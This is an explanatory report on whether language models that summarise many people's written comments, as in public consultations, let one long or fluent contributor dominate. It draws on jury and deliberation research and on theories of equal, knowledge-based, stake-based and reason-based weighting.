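# Whose input dominates when language models synthesize many people's written views

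## What does a language model do when it merges many people's views, and what would it mean for one person to dominate?

A large language model can take in hundreds of written opinions and produce one text on behalf of the group, such as a summary for officials, a report, or a consensus statement for the members to accept. Governments, online deliberation platforms and AI companies have begun to use models this way because the same work takes people weeks or months. In juries and committees, people who speak at length or with confidence often sway the result more than others. A model that merges written views might repeat that pattern or remove it.

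Suppose a council proposes to cut the speed limit on Mill Road from 30 to 20 miles an hour, and five residents comment. Anna sends 300 polished words asking for 20 during school hours only, because an all-day limit would slow the number 7 bus and nobody would enforce it at night. The other four write a sentence each. Ben writes "Make it 20, my kids cross there." Carla writes "20 please, cars go far too fast." Dev writes "Yes to 20." Ewa writes "Leave it at 30, the buses are late enough already."

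The council gives all five comments to a model and asks for the group's view. One possible summary is "The most common wish is for a 20 limit, for safety. One resident would confine it to school hours and one would keep 30." Another is "Residents want safer speeds near the school without delays to buses, and favour a 20 limit during school hours." An official who had not seen the comments would have no reason to distrust either summary. But the second presents Anna's plan as the group's, even though the other four residents asked for something else.

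In this report, Anna and her neighbours are contributors, and their comments are contributions. The synthesizer is the model, or chain of model calls, that merges the contributions, and the synthesis is the resulting text. A contribution's stance is what it argues for or against. Its writing style is everything that can change while the stance and the reasons stay fixed, such as length, fluency, confidence, register and dialect.

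### Who uses such systems

Much of the current use is in government. English planning authorities have tried PlanAI, a tool that summarises comments on local plans. Greenwich alone had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents to process, according to the UK housing ministry's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). The UK Department for Transport uses Gemini models to find themes in public feedback within hours, Google reports. Victoria University of Wellington's *Trialling large language models to summarise responses to public consultations* covers tests of three language models by three New Zealand ministries. California has used AI to summarise public employees' ideas in a way that let officials trace recommendations back to specific comments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Mahajan's *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated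 public consultation* (2026) audits the summaries from Canada's consultation on its AI strategy.

For *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to draw propositions from conversations with more than 2,500 Americans, who then voted on the propositions. AI developers do similar work on their own products. For *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers turned feedback from about 1,000 people into proposed changes to OpenAI's document that sets out how its models should behave. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the company's model Claude interviewed 80,508 users and sorted their answers.

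### Three designs, and where weight can enter

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing until it predicts well which word, or fragment of a word, comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions. The prompt is the text that the model continues. In a consultation tool, it usually has a fixed part and a changing part. DSIT's *Consult*, the public record of a tool that the UK government built for its own departments, describes how software loads a template of instructions, inserts the public's responses, and splits them across several prompts if they are too long for one.

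Nothing in that routine gives each person an equal share. The model receives the Mill Road comments as one stretch of 327 words, and Anna wrote 92% of them. A capable model can easily count five people and follow an instruction to treat them alike, but that equal treatment has to come from the instruction and the training.

The simplest design puts every contribution into a single prompt and runs the model once. This can give contributions unequal weight in three ways. First, models draw on some parts of a long prompt more than others. Second, a 40-word synthesis can't include everything, and Anna has supplied most of the material to select from. Third, the wording can make a proposal seem more or less widely supported, depending on whether it follows "residents want" or "one resident suggests".

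*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this design by having 18 models summarise opinions from 300 Americans, who answered each of ten questions. The summaries under-represented minority stances, and the order of the opinions in the prompt affected the results. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes one-step summaries that present a consensus nobody had reached, although some strong models, including GPT-5, could summarise divided opinion reasonably well in one step.

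The instruction, which is the fixed part of the prompt, also affects the synthesis. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested single-prompt synthesis with three versions of the instruction that differed in one clause. Adding a request to be specific raised one judge model's rating of how actionable the statements were from 1.8 to 3.9 on a five-point scale, and a second judge model's rating from 1.4 to 2.9. But when the judges compared how well the specific and plain statements represented participants, the specific version won 26% of comparisons under one judge and 87% under the other. So whoever writes the instruction can change the synthesis substantially, regardless of contributors' styles, and a representativeness score from a single judge model deserves some suspicion.

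Designers use a batch-and-merge method when there is too much text for one prompt, or when they don't trust the model to read a long prompt well. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, describe the general technique, which is to split the input, summarise each part, and then merge the summaries, repeatedly if necessary. They warn that each round of merging can amplify errors from the previous one.

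Suppose that on Mill Road, Anna and Dev are in one batch and the other three residents are in another. The first batch summary might read "residents propose 20 in school hours, with some support for an all-day limit", and the second "residents favour 20, with one concern about buses". If neither summary says how many people it covers, the merging step receives two paragraphs with nothing to show that one represents more residents. Anna's plan comes first in one of those paragraphs, so the weight it gets depends on who happened to share her batch.

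Consult avoids part of this problem. It labels each response as for or against the proposal, batches responses by that label, extracts topics from each batch, and condenses them into one list. It then goes back to every response and marks which topics appear in it, so a three-word response and a three-page response can each be counted once under a topic. This last pass cannot restore a concern that was lost when the list was condensed, and the method depends on the model reading stances correctly. In DSIT's evaluation, the model matched a senior policy adviser's judgement of agreement or disagreement about 85% of the time, roughly as well as human labellers did. Tests on synthetic responses also found that the list of themes was robust to poor grammar and spelling. That is mildly reassuring about one element of style, but the tests did not measure how much prominence each theme gets.

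The most careful comparison of these two designs comes from a related task, summarising European Parliament debates. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested five models on it. When all the speeches were in one prompt, the models tended to leave out those in the middle, and telling them to give all speakers equal attention did not help. Summarising each speech separately under fixed headings (issue, position, argument, proposal) and then merging the summaries reduced this position bias in every model, though gaps between parties and between languages remained. Fixed headings could plausibly shrink the advantage of length as well, since Anna and Dev would each get one form. But Dev's form would have a position and three blanks, so the advantage would return if the merging step gave more weight to fuller forms. Cunningham and colleagues did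 not test this. The choice of design does not always change the result much. When OpenAI had a model read its feedback in large batches and also one conversation at a time, the resulting proposals overlapped substantially.

The candidate-and-vote design separates writing statements from choosing among them. One model writes many candidate statements. A second model, an opinion-conditioned reward model, uses each person's contribution to predict how much that person would agree with each candidate. An aggregation rule, meaning a formula or voting method, then combines the predictions to pick a winner. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system for finding common ground.

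In the Mill Road example, the candidates are "20 all day", "20 in school hours" and "keep 30". The table gives a possible true ranking for each resident and a set of predictions with one mistake.

| Contributor | True ranking | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | school hours, keep 30, all day | same |
| Ben | all day, school hours, keep 30 | same |
| Carla | all day, school hours, keep 30 | same |
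| Dev | all day, school hours, keep 30 | school hours, all day, keep 30 |
| Ewa | keep 30, school hours, all day | same |

With the true rankings, "20 all day" beats each rival by three votes to two, and Anna's 300 words count as one ballot. With the predicted rankings, "20 in school hours" beats "all day" by three to two and "keep 30" by four to one. The model had only "Yes to 20" from Dev, and one wrong guess about him changed the outcome. Everyone has one vote, but unequal weight enters here because the model may predict some people's rankings more accurately than others'. Reading, selection and wording still matter because they determine which candidates exist, and Ewa's first choice cannot win if "keep 30" is not among them.

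Holding an election among candidate statements does not guarantee a more representative text either. Low and colleagues compared ten methods, sorted by who writes the candidates and who chooses among them. When one model call wrote 15 candidates and participants' AI agents ranked them, the winner beat the single-prompt statement in only 24% of comparisons under one judge model and 36% under the other. The platform's own method, in which the agents both write and rank candidates, won 62% and 93%. The test covered ten deliberations, AI agents had written the opinions on their users' behalf, and the platform's own statements had built up over weeks. The results are therefore a reason to be cautious about the election design, but they don't reliably rank the methods.

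### Influence and coverage

There are two different things one might mean by saying that a synthesis reflects a person. Influence is how much the synthesis would change if that person's contribution were absent or different. Coverage is how closely the synthesis matches what the person said, whatever the cause of the match. Write $C$ for the set of contributions, $c_i$ for the one from person $i$, and $S(C)$ for the synthesis. Then, for removal,

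$$\text{influence}(i) = \text{distance}\big(S(C),\, S(C \setminus \{c_i\})\big)$$

$$\text{coverage}(i) = \text{similarity}\big(c_i,\, S(C)\big)$$

Coverage needs one synthesis. Influence needs at least two, one of which describes a consultation that never took place.

Dev's case shows that a person can have full coverage and no influence. The first synthesis above opens with "the most common wish is for a 20 limit", which is exactly what he asked for. Without his comment, two people would still want 20, one would want school hours and one would want 30, so that sentence would still be true and the synthesis would not need to change. Ewa is in a similar position in the synthesis that adopts Anna's plan. Her worry about buses is included, but Anna raised it too, so it would still be there without Ewa's comment.

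Real evaluations also show this gap between coverage and influence. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected 4,500 ratings to train a model that scores summaries. Each rater first wrote an opinion and then judged how well a summary represented it. None of those opinions had gone into the summaries, so a summary could cover a rater's view well even though the rater had no influence on it. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues point out that a summary can ignore a speaker and still score well on standard metrics if someone else with a similar position is present. Jigsaw reports that over 90% of participants felt represented in a summary, which is also a measure of coverage.

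A person can have little influence without being treated unfairly. Removing any one of Ben, Carla and Dev changes the synthesis little, but removing all three eliminates the support for an all-day limit. A lone dissenter like Ewa can have visible influence even in a fair synthesis, because the clause about keeping 30 depends on her. Influence also depends on the format. Anthropic assigned each interviewee one main hope for AI, so every person moved the published percentages by the same tiny amount, but Claude also picked out quotations, where a few people's words represented thousands. Since influence can be unequal even in a fair synthesis, one person dominates only when their contribution moves the synthesis much further than the number of people behind it, or the reasons in it, can account for.

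### Numbers, reasons and writing style

A view can gain weight because more people hold it. If ten more residents wrote in favour of school hours, the synthesis ought to shift towards Anna's plan. Some PlanAI reports at first did not make clear how many responses each issue had drawn, and the planning teams had to adjust the tool. MHCLG also states that the tool does not weight views. It may well apply no explicit weights, but any report puts some issues first and gives some more space, and readers will take that as weight. The unit of counting also matters, because a tally of comments favours whoever sends the most, and Greenwich's respondents averaged five comments each.

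Views can overwhelm all others when enough people share them. For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers and their collaborators collected criteria for good chatbot answers from about 1,000 people and reduced them to at most four per question, mainly by average rating. They acknowledge that the short version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants. A well-written minority view could lose this way as easily as a clumsy one.

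A view may also get more space because of the reasons given for it. Only Anna mentions enforcement at night, but an official may still want that point in the report. Some tools build in a preference for reasons. Cosla, which maintains an unofficial version of Jigsaw's software, documents a step that scores quotations for reasoning, personal stories and curiosity, and by default shows the highest-scoring ones first. People disagree about whether good reasons should get extra space, but giving it to them is at least defensible.

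The remaining kind of weight comes from writing style, and it is the kind at issue here. Anna could have given the same stance and reasons in 20 words: "20 in school hours only: all day would slow the number 7 bus, and nobody would enforce it at night." If the synthesis leads with her plan when she writes 300 words but mentions it only in a subordinate clause when she writes 20, the extra 280 words gave her plan a prominence that neither her neighbours' support nor her arguments can explain.

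Several ordinary steps could reward style by accident. A classifier that scores reasoning may give high scores to text that merely sounds reasoned. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove ambiguous or unclear criteria before merging the rest. They kept many ungrammatical and misspelt ones but left out anyone whose meaning did not come through. Neither example shows that style changed a result, which is hard to show with ordinary consultation data because people who write more usually give more reasons. A council that finds its synthesis matches long comments better than short ones still does not know whether the arguments or the prose caused the closer match.

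## Who dominates when people deliberate with one another?

Researchers who study human groups face the same difficulty as the council. In *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, Kim (2025) analysed transcripts from two days of online discussion and found a correlation of 0.95 between how long people spoke and how many of their speeches contained a relevant argument. A correlation that high makes it hard to tell whether a talkative person persuades by talking or by arguing.

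Studies of dominance also measure different things. How much each person speaks is the easiest to record. Many researchers instead ask the members afterwards who led the group or was influential. Only some check whether the group's decision moved towards what particular people wanted at the start, which is closest to influence as defined above. In most of these studies, people of high social status speak more and usually get more credit, but the evidence that they change decisions is much weaker.

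### Jury research

Much of the early evidence comes from juries, where strangers of different status must agree on a verdict. The Chicago Jury Project began in the 1950s by recording real deliberations. Devine writes in *Jury Decision Making*, a review of 45 years of research, that recording several federal court juries in 1955 provoked strong protests. The researchers then used mock juries instead.

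Fred Strodtbeck and his colleagues took people from the ordinary jury rolls, played them a recorded trial and recorded their discussion. Men in high-status occupations spoke the most. When the jurors later named the members who had most helped the group reach its decision, they also favoured high-status men. The choice of foreman was even more lopsided. *Gentlewomen of the Jury*, a review of research on gender and juries, reports that the juries chose business proprietors three and a half times as often as labourers, and women only a fifth as often as expected by chance.

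Some of high-status jurors' advantage depended on where they sat. Erlanger, in *Jury Research in America*, describes a follow-up in which these jurors tended to take the head of the table. Whoever sat there spoke more and was more likely to become foreman, apart from any effect of status.

The choice of foreperson matters because forepersons speak more than other jurors and the others see them as more influential. *Gentlewomen of the Jury* reports that in several mock civil trials, the damages a jury awarded were more closely related to the foreperson's initial preference than to other jurors'. This is some of the better evidence that a person's standing in a group affects the outcome, although the same pattern would appear if juries chose forepersons whose views were near the middle of the group's.

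The gap between men and women has narrowed since then but has not closed. In the early 1970s, women led 14 of 155 Texas juries (9%), compared with the 46% expected by chance. In a 2007 study, men led 71% of 179 juries. Feller, who examined videos of 22 mock juries for a doctoral dissertation, found women and people of colour still under-represented as leaders.

Later research on participation found many of the same divisions. In the mock juries studied by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983), men spoke more than women, and jurors with more education, higher incomes and better jobs spoke more than the rest. York and Cornwell (2006) surveyed people after jury service and found that jurors regarded forepersons as more influential, and that forepersons were disproportionately men with higher-status occupations.

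In *Representation through Participation* (2011), Cornwell and Hans analysed questionnaires from 2,189 jurors on 302 real felony juries in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. The researchers could not listen to the deliberations, so they asked jurors to rate how much they had taken part on a scale from 1 to 7. Jurors without a college degree rated their participation about a quarter of a point lower than jurors with postgraduate education did, a small gap of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Men and women gave similar ratings overall. Black jurors rated their participation 0.4 points higher than white jurors did, the opposite of what Cornwell and Hans had expected from earlier work on small groups.

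However, self-ratings are a weak measure of how much jurors talked. A third of the jurors chose the top rating, and a juror who spoke twice might feel that was a lot. Another team recorded real civil juries in Arizona and did find that men spoke more than women.

These participation figures don't show who changed a verdict, and studies of verdicts give less reason to think that individuals dominate. In the studies that Erlanger reviewed, the side with a majority on the first ballot won about 90% of the time, so one persuasive juror could seldom have reversed the result. In Rita Simon's mock insanity trials, jurors with a high-school education tended to be more influential than those who had been to college or only to grade school, so influence did not simply rise with status.

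*Active Minorities and Social Influence*, a thesis on members who dissent from the rest of their group, gives the clearest warning against judging influence by reputation. Dissenting women shifted the others' views as much as dissenting men did, but group members of both sexes rated the women as less influential. A study that only asked people who had been influential would have reported a gap in influence that did not exist.

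### How a status cue becomes influence

The main sociological explanation for these patterns is expectation states theory, which Joseph Berger and his colleagues developed. It applies to groups whose members share a task and want to get it right.

Suppose Anna and her neighbours meet to agree on a speed limit for Mill Road, and Anna mentions that she is a solicitor. Legal training has little to do with traffic, but people associate the job with general competence, and unless something breaks that association, they expect Anna to have more useful things to say than Ben, who drives a van. So they look at her when a question comes up, wait longer for her to answer and let her finish, and she ends up speaking more. They also judge her suggestions more favourably, and when she and Ben disagree, Ben is more likely to give way. Her prominence then seems to confirm that she was worth listening to.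 Ben shares the group's expectations, so he may hold back even if nobody tries to silence him.

Berger's group expressed the step about giving way as an equation. When person $p$ disagrees with person $o$, the probability that $p$ keeps to the original view is

$$P(p \text{ stays}) = m + q\,(e_p - e_o)$$

$e_p$ and $e_o$ are the levels of competence that $p$ expects from themselves and from the other person. The constant $m$ is how often people hold their ground against an equal, and $q$ is how strongly the difference in expectations affects them. If, to use invented numbers, $m = 0.6$, $q = 0.1$ and the gap is one unit in Anna's favour, Anna would hold her ground in 70% of her disagreements with Ben, and Ben would hold his in 50%.

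Researchers usually test this with almost no social contact. Two people who cannot see each other learn one fact about each other's status and then judge ambiguous images. After each answer, the experimenter tells them that their partner disagreed, whether or not this is true, and lets them change their answer. In an early version, James Moore (1968) told junior-college students that their partner attended either Stanford or a high school. Those who believed they were working with a Stanford student changed their answers more often.

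In ordinary groups it is harder to say whether such deference is a mistake, because education sometimes gives people knowledge relevant to the task, and then it is reasonable to listen to them more. To tell mistaken deference from reasonable deference, a researcher has to hold the argument fixed and change only who makes it. Kim cites an experiment of this kind by Beauvais (2021), in which identical arguments carried less authority when they came from a character who seemed to be a woman.

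A group's rules can weaken the effect of status. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) had 94 groups of five people discuss how to redistribute income, and varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. Under majority rule, women who were outnumbered spoke much less than their share of the time. The gap closed when women were most of the group under majority rule, or when they were few under unanimity. A plausible reason is that a majority of men can decide without the only woman in the group, while a group that must be unanimous has to find out what she thinks.

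### Speaking time and confidence

Speaking time is a result of status, but it also influences how others see the speaker. Marianne Schmid Mast's 2002 meta-analysis of studies on dominance and speaking time found that people who talk more strike others as more dominant. The strongest version of this idea, the "babble hypothesis", holds that the quantity of talk determines who becomes a leader and the quality makes no difference.

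In *Testing the Babble Hypothesis* (2020), MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues studied 33 groups of students who worked together on a simulated mission or business and then nominated leaders. Students who spoke longer received more nominations, even after the researchers accounted for intelligence, personality and gender. The researchers also allowed for the possibility that some people spoke more because the group already treated them as leaders. Men received about one more vote than women on average, according to the World Economic Forum's *People who speak more are more likely to be considered leaders* (2021).

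In *Signaling with babble?*, Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues repeated the test with 38 teams and a different task. Team members noticed how much each of the others spoke, and those who seemed to speak more were more likely to emerge as leaders. Gender made little further difference once the researchers took speaking time into account.

These are good reasons to believe that talking a lot makes a person look like a leader, but they do not establish that the content is irrelevant. Accounting for a speaker's intelligence does not account for what the speaker said, since a person of average intelligence may still make the most useful suggestions in a given discussion. MacLaren raised a similar doubt in an interview for PsyPost's *People who speak more are more likely to be viewed as leaders* (2021), where he suggested that speaking time might stand in for interruptions, posture or changes of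 pitch, or that researchers have not yet found a good way to measure what people say. A person can also be nominated as leader and still not get the decision they wanted.

Anderson and Kilduff (2009) came closer to measuring decisions. They put students into groups of four to solve maths problems from a business-school entrance test. Students with dominant personalities offered more answers, and both their teammates and outside observers rated them as more competent than their ability justified. For 94% of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anyone proposed. Easy problems would account for some of that, since the first answer would often be right. But the result suggests that confident people gain influence partly by going first, before others have committed to an answer.

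Written comments have no exact equivalent of going first. The closest is appearing near the top of the list, and the order of opinions in a prompt did affect the summaries in one of the tests described earlier. Confident delivery may also matter. Erlanger mentions a 1924 experiment, with students as jurors, which suggested that a witness's apparent self-confidence could affect a jury more than the logic of the testimony. An experiment that old and artificial is weak evidence on its own.

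### Advantaged people can talk more without moving the group

If status leads to more talk and more talk leads to influence, a group's opinions should drift towards those of its advantaged members. Critics of deliberation, who complain that it favours the articulate, expect this. Deliberative polls can test it. Participants answer a questionnaire, read briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, put questions to experts and then answer the same questionnaire again. Researchers can see how far opinions moved without asking participants who they thought was influential.

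Kim studied a poll of this kind from 2021, in which 664 young Americans made 9,810 speeches in 116 groups of about ten. Men spoke 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second. On the same two days, white participants spoke 22% and 27% longer than participants of colour, and people with a degree spoke 30% and 54% longer than those still studying for one. Men, white participants and people with a degree also made more speeches containing an argument, and men used somewhat more formal language.

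These gaps are averages, and speaking time varied widely from person to person. Gender, race and education together explained only 2% to 3% of the variation. On the second day, the least educated participants spoke 26% longer than the undergraduates.

To find out whether the extra talk mattered, Kim checked whether each group's average opinion on each issue had moved towards what its advantaged members thought beforehand. It had in 48% to 58% of the 460 combinations of group and issue, depending on the definition of advantage. If advantaged members had no extra influence, the figure would be expected to be near 50%.

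Kim also tested whether individuals deferred to the most expressive quarter of their group, ranked by a combination of speaking time, number of turns, arguments and formal language. On six of the eight issues there was no clear overall effect. On ranked-choice voting, participants moved towards the expressive members' views. On whether a climate jobs programme should give priority to vulnerable communities, a wider gap between a participant and the expressive members was associated with lower support for the proposal. The least educated participants deferred more than others on a wealth tax and a regional minimum income, but less on funding for the jobs programme. With this many comparisons, some of these results are probably due to chance.

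Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn (2022) reached a similar conclusion from much more data: 2,601 combinations of group and issue in 21 deliberative polls. They found no regular or strong movement towards the views of the socially advantaged, and the slight tendency they did find was away from those views.

This is strong evidence against the idea that advantaged people always win, but it has limits. The measure counts how often a group moved towards its advantaged members and ignores how far it moved, so a group that moved a long way towards them on three issues and slightly away from them on three others would still score 50%. The result also may not apply to other settings, because everyone in a deliberative poll reads the same briefing and hears the same experts, which gives people information that doesn't come from each other. In Kim's case, software also managed the discussion, and participants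 pressed a button to ask to speak. Most of these participants were students, and the sample was not representative of young Americans.

Unequal influence appears worse in less structured settings. Kim cites Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), who found that well-educated leaders strongly influenced less educated participants at unstructured public meetings in sub-Saharan Africa. Kim also cites a 2024 study by Karpowitz and colleagues in which jurors of colour changed their opinions more often than white jurors did, which altered verdicts. The format probably explains much of the difference between these findings and the deliberative polls, although none of these studies tested the same discussion with and without structure.

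### What is left when people only send text

Most of the ways one person can dominate a meeting disappear when people send in written comments. Readers can't hear a contributor's voice or see their age, skin colour or clothes, and contributors can't interrupt, sit at the head of the table or keep others from speaking. Readers can still notice the comment's length, vocabulary and grammar, how confident it sounds, and whatever the contributor chooses to reveal, such as a name, a job or a qualification.

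Experiments with typed discussion suggest that removing physical cues reduces the dominance of higher-status members. Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna (1991) formed groups of one graduate student and three first-year undergraduates, and had each group make some decisions in person and others by email. In person, the graduate student dominated the discussion and was more often the first to argue for a particular choice, and arguing first brought extra influence. By email, participation and influence were more equal, and the undergraduates were about as likely as the graduate student to argue first.

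Weisband, Schneider and Connolly (1995) found less equality in a series of similar experiments. High-status members participated more and had more influence than the others, whether the group met in person or typed. The results may differ because these experiments drew attention to each member's status by labelling it. That would fit Moore's result, in which the name of a college was enough to make students defer to a partner they never saw. A contributor who opens with "As a transport engineer" supplies a similar label, though that one may be relevant.

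In a mock-jury experiment by Jessica Salerno and Liana Peter-Hagene, a juror's name and a few expressions of anger changed how persuasive the juror was. Participants looked at evidence from a murder trial, chose a verdict and then exchanged typed messages with what they believed were five other jurors, whose messages the researchers had written in advance. Four of these supposed jurors agreed with the participant, and one held out. The holdout made the same arguments in every version, but had either a man's or a woman's name and sometimes expressed anger. Anger made the man more persuasive and the woman less so, according to The Jury Expert's *Expressing anger increases male jurors' influence but decreases female jurors' influence* (2016). ASU News' *Study shows angry men gain influence and angry women lose influence* reports that the pattern appeared among both male and female participants.

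This is close to a rewriting test with human readers, because the arguments stayed fixed while the tone and the name changed. It also suggests that the effect of an emphatic style depends on the supposed author, since the same angry sentence helped one and hurt another. A study of tone that left out names could miss both effects if they cancelled out.

Length and vocabulary are harder to judge because most of the evidence on them comes from speech. They were separate cues in Kim's transcripts, where formal language had a correlation of only 0.16 with speaking time on the first day and 0.08 on the second. If the same holds in writing, a council that cut every comment to the same length would barely reduce differences in vocabulary.

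The standards people use to judge contributions can also favor some participants over others. Kim describes research on Europolis, a deliberative poll on European Union policy, in which working-class participants had reasons for their views but scored lower on a common index of deliberative quality. This was mainly because they seldom mentioned the global economy, which counted on the index as a sign of concern for the common good.

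Length also works differently in writing than in speech. In a meeting, the time Anna spends speaking leaves less time for Ben. If she writes 300 words, he can still write 300 of his own, and the two comments compete for space only in the synthesis.

Writing does not remove the inequality that arises when some people stay silent, either. On the first day of Kim's poll, 61 of 589 participants never spoke, and the odds of staying silent were almost four times as high for the least educated as for undergraduates. The equivalent in a written consultation is a resident who sends nothing, or who expects little attention and writes only "Yes to 20".

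## Should every contribution carry the same weight?

To say that a synthesizer gives one person's views too much weight, you need a view of how much weight they should have, and people disagree about that. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Habermas Machine's first group statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers. After participants wrote critiques, the revised statements tended to over-weight minority views. That is a fault if everyone should count equally, but it may be an improvement if a group statement should be acceptable even to its unhappiest member.

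Each contributor might deserve equal weight as one person among others, or their weight might depend on what they know, what they stand to lose or how good their reasons are.

### One person, one share

Political theorists widely regard equal weight for each individual's opinion as the defining feature of democracy, according to *Equality of power and fair public decision making*. The usual argument is that people have equal moral worth. *Justifying the Jury* adds that citizens have an interest in "epistemic respect", the recognition that they are presumptively as competent to judge as anyone else. An official who discounts Dev's view because he wrote only "Yes to 20" denies him that respect.

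Equal weight is easier to define for a vote than for a synthesis. In a synthesis, it makes more sense as a rule about claims of support than as a rule about space. Giving each of the five residents a fifth of the text would be silly, since Dev's view takes only a few words to report. But three people who want the same thing should count three times as much as one person towards a claim about what "most residents want", however much each wrote. This leaves open how much space their reasons should get.

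### Weight by knowledge

The best case for unequal weight is mathematical. Suppose the council asks a factual question: would an all-day 20 limit make the number 7 bus miss its timetable? Anna is right about such things 90% of the time, and each of her four neighbours is right 60% of the time. Before anyone answers, yes and no are equally likely. Anna says yes and all four neighbours say no.

Anna's answer multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1, which is 9. Each neighbour's answer multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Together, the five answers give

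$$9 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4 = \tfrac{16}{9} \approx 1.78$$

so yes is still the better bet, with a probability of 64%. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, and a person who is right with probability $p$ gets the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Anna's weight is 2.20, more than five times each neighbour's weight of 0.41. Four neighbours have a combined weight of only 1.62, and it would take six to outvote her.

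Shapley and Grofman (1984) show in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* that no rule does better than a vote with these weights if people judge independently and the two answers start out equally likely. A simple majority of the five residents would be right 79% of the time, against 90% for Anna alone. But leaving the decision to the best judge isn't always optimal. In Shapley and Grofman's example, two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. The best member alone is right 90.0% of the time, a simple majority 87.7% and the weighted vote 92.7%. The three weaker judges improve the result because they break the tie when the two stronger ones disagree.

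Public consultations seldom meet the conditions for this result. It requires knowing each person's $p$, an assumption that Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, call very restrictive. Shapley and Grofman suggest using track records or having experts rate one another, but a resident who comments once on one street has no track record. A synthesizer would have to guess $p$ from the text, and could guess wrong. Suppose Anna is right 60% of the time, like everyone else, but writes like someone who is right 90% of the time. The weighted rule would then follow her every time and be right 60% of the time, while a simple majority of the same five people would be right 68% of the time. This mistake is realistic, given that dominant students in the maths experiment described earlier seemed more competent than they were.

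People's judgements also have to be independent. If six neighbours each look into the timetable and say no, they should outweigh Anna. If all six copied their answer from one leaflet, they supply one person's worth of evidence and should get a combined weight of 0.41. Shapley and Grofman propose grouping people with correlated judgements into blocs and weighting each bloc as a single voter. This conflicts with equal weight per person, because six people who copy a campaign's wording are still six people who want what it asks for.

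Finally, the question must have a right answer. Whether the bus will run late has one, but whether a safer crossing justifies a three-minute delay does not, or at least not one that anybody could check. Shapley and Grofman suggest that "correct" could then mean whatever the majority of an infinitely large electorate would choose. But competence would then mean agreeing with the majority, and the formula would give a negative weight to anyone who usually disagreed with that majority, which would be perverse in a consultation.

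Even when the conditions hold, weighting matters less as groups grow. A simple majority of 101 independent people who are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time. In *One person, one weight*, Baharad, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi (2022) simulated large groups with varied skills and found that the best weighting almost always picks the same winner as a simple majority. So the case for weighting by knowledge is strongest for a small panel of forecasters with known records, and weak for a consultation with thousands of respondents.

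### Weight by what is at stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. A person's stake is how much a decision affects their interests, and strong feelings alone don't give someone a stake. On this view, people should have equal votes when their stakes are roughly equal, and someone with nothing at stake should have no vote.

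An all-day limit of 20 beats keeping 30 by three votes to two. Suppose that Ewa needs the number 7 to reach hospital appointments, and that the all-day limit would lower her well-being by 6 units. It would lower Anna's by 1, but raise Ben's by 2 and Carla's and Dev's by 1 each. If each person's vote counts in proportion to how much that person would gain or lose, keeping 30 wins by 7 to 4.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this. If everyone votes for their own interests, and each vote counts in proportion to how much the choice matters to the voter, the option with the higher total well-being always wins. Their formula can also give more weight to losses for people who are already badly off. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, found that without information about stakes, the winning option can be arbitrarily worse than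 the best one, but that reweighting voters by their stakes can limit the gap.

The Habermas Machine's simulated election doesn't account for unequal stakes because it uses predicted rankings, and a ranking can't show that Ewa needs the bus for hospital visits while Dev would barely notice the change. Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings partly because it is doubtful that strength of preference can be compared between people. A system that tried to compare it might also reward people who exaggerate.

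Written comments can also leave out what is at stake for the writer, as Ewa's does by not mentioning the hospital. A synthesizer that inferred stakes from prose would favour people who describe their circumstances well. A council that wanted to weight by stakes would do better to ask everyone the same questions, such as whether they live on the road and how often they take the bus. It would still have to choose a formula, and supporters of weighting by stakes disagree about which one to use. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, defend a different way of weighting votes from Brighouse and Fleurbaey's, which they argue is open to serious objections.

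### Weight by reasons

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give people more power when they have more at stake, but not when they are more competent, because technical knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. They accept that experts will have more influence in discussion, as long as that influence comes from persuading others who then vote for themselves.

This is close to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideal that only the "unforced force of the better argument" should govern discussion. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues describe his "ideal speech situation" as a thought experiment in which people make and answer every argument, and weigh them all without coercion. By this standard, Anna may deserve some extra weight, since only she mentions enforcement at night.

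But Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat influence through reasons as legitimate because other people have considered the reasons and accepted them. When a model synthesizes the five comments, Ben, Carla and Dev never see Anna's argument. If the synthesis moves towards her plan, it does so without her having persuaded her neighbours. Her reason deserves space in the synthesis, where an official can consider it, but it does not justify the words "residents want". The Habermas Machine partly addresses this problem by letting participants criticise the group statement before it produces a revision.

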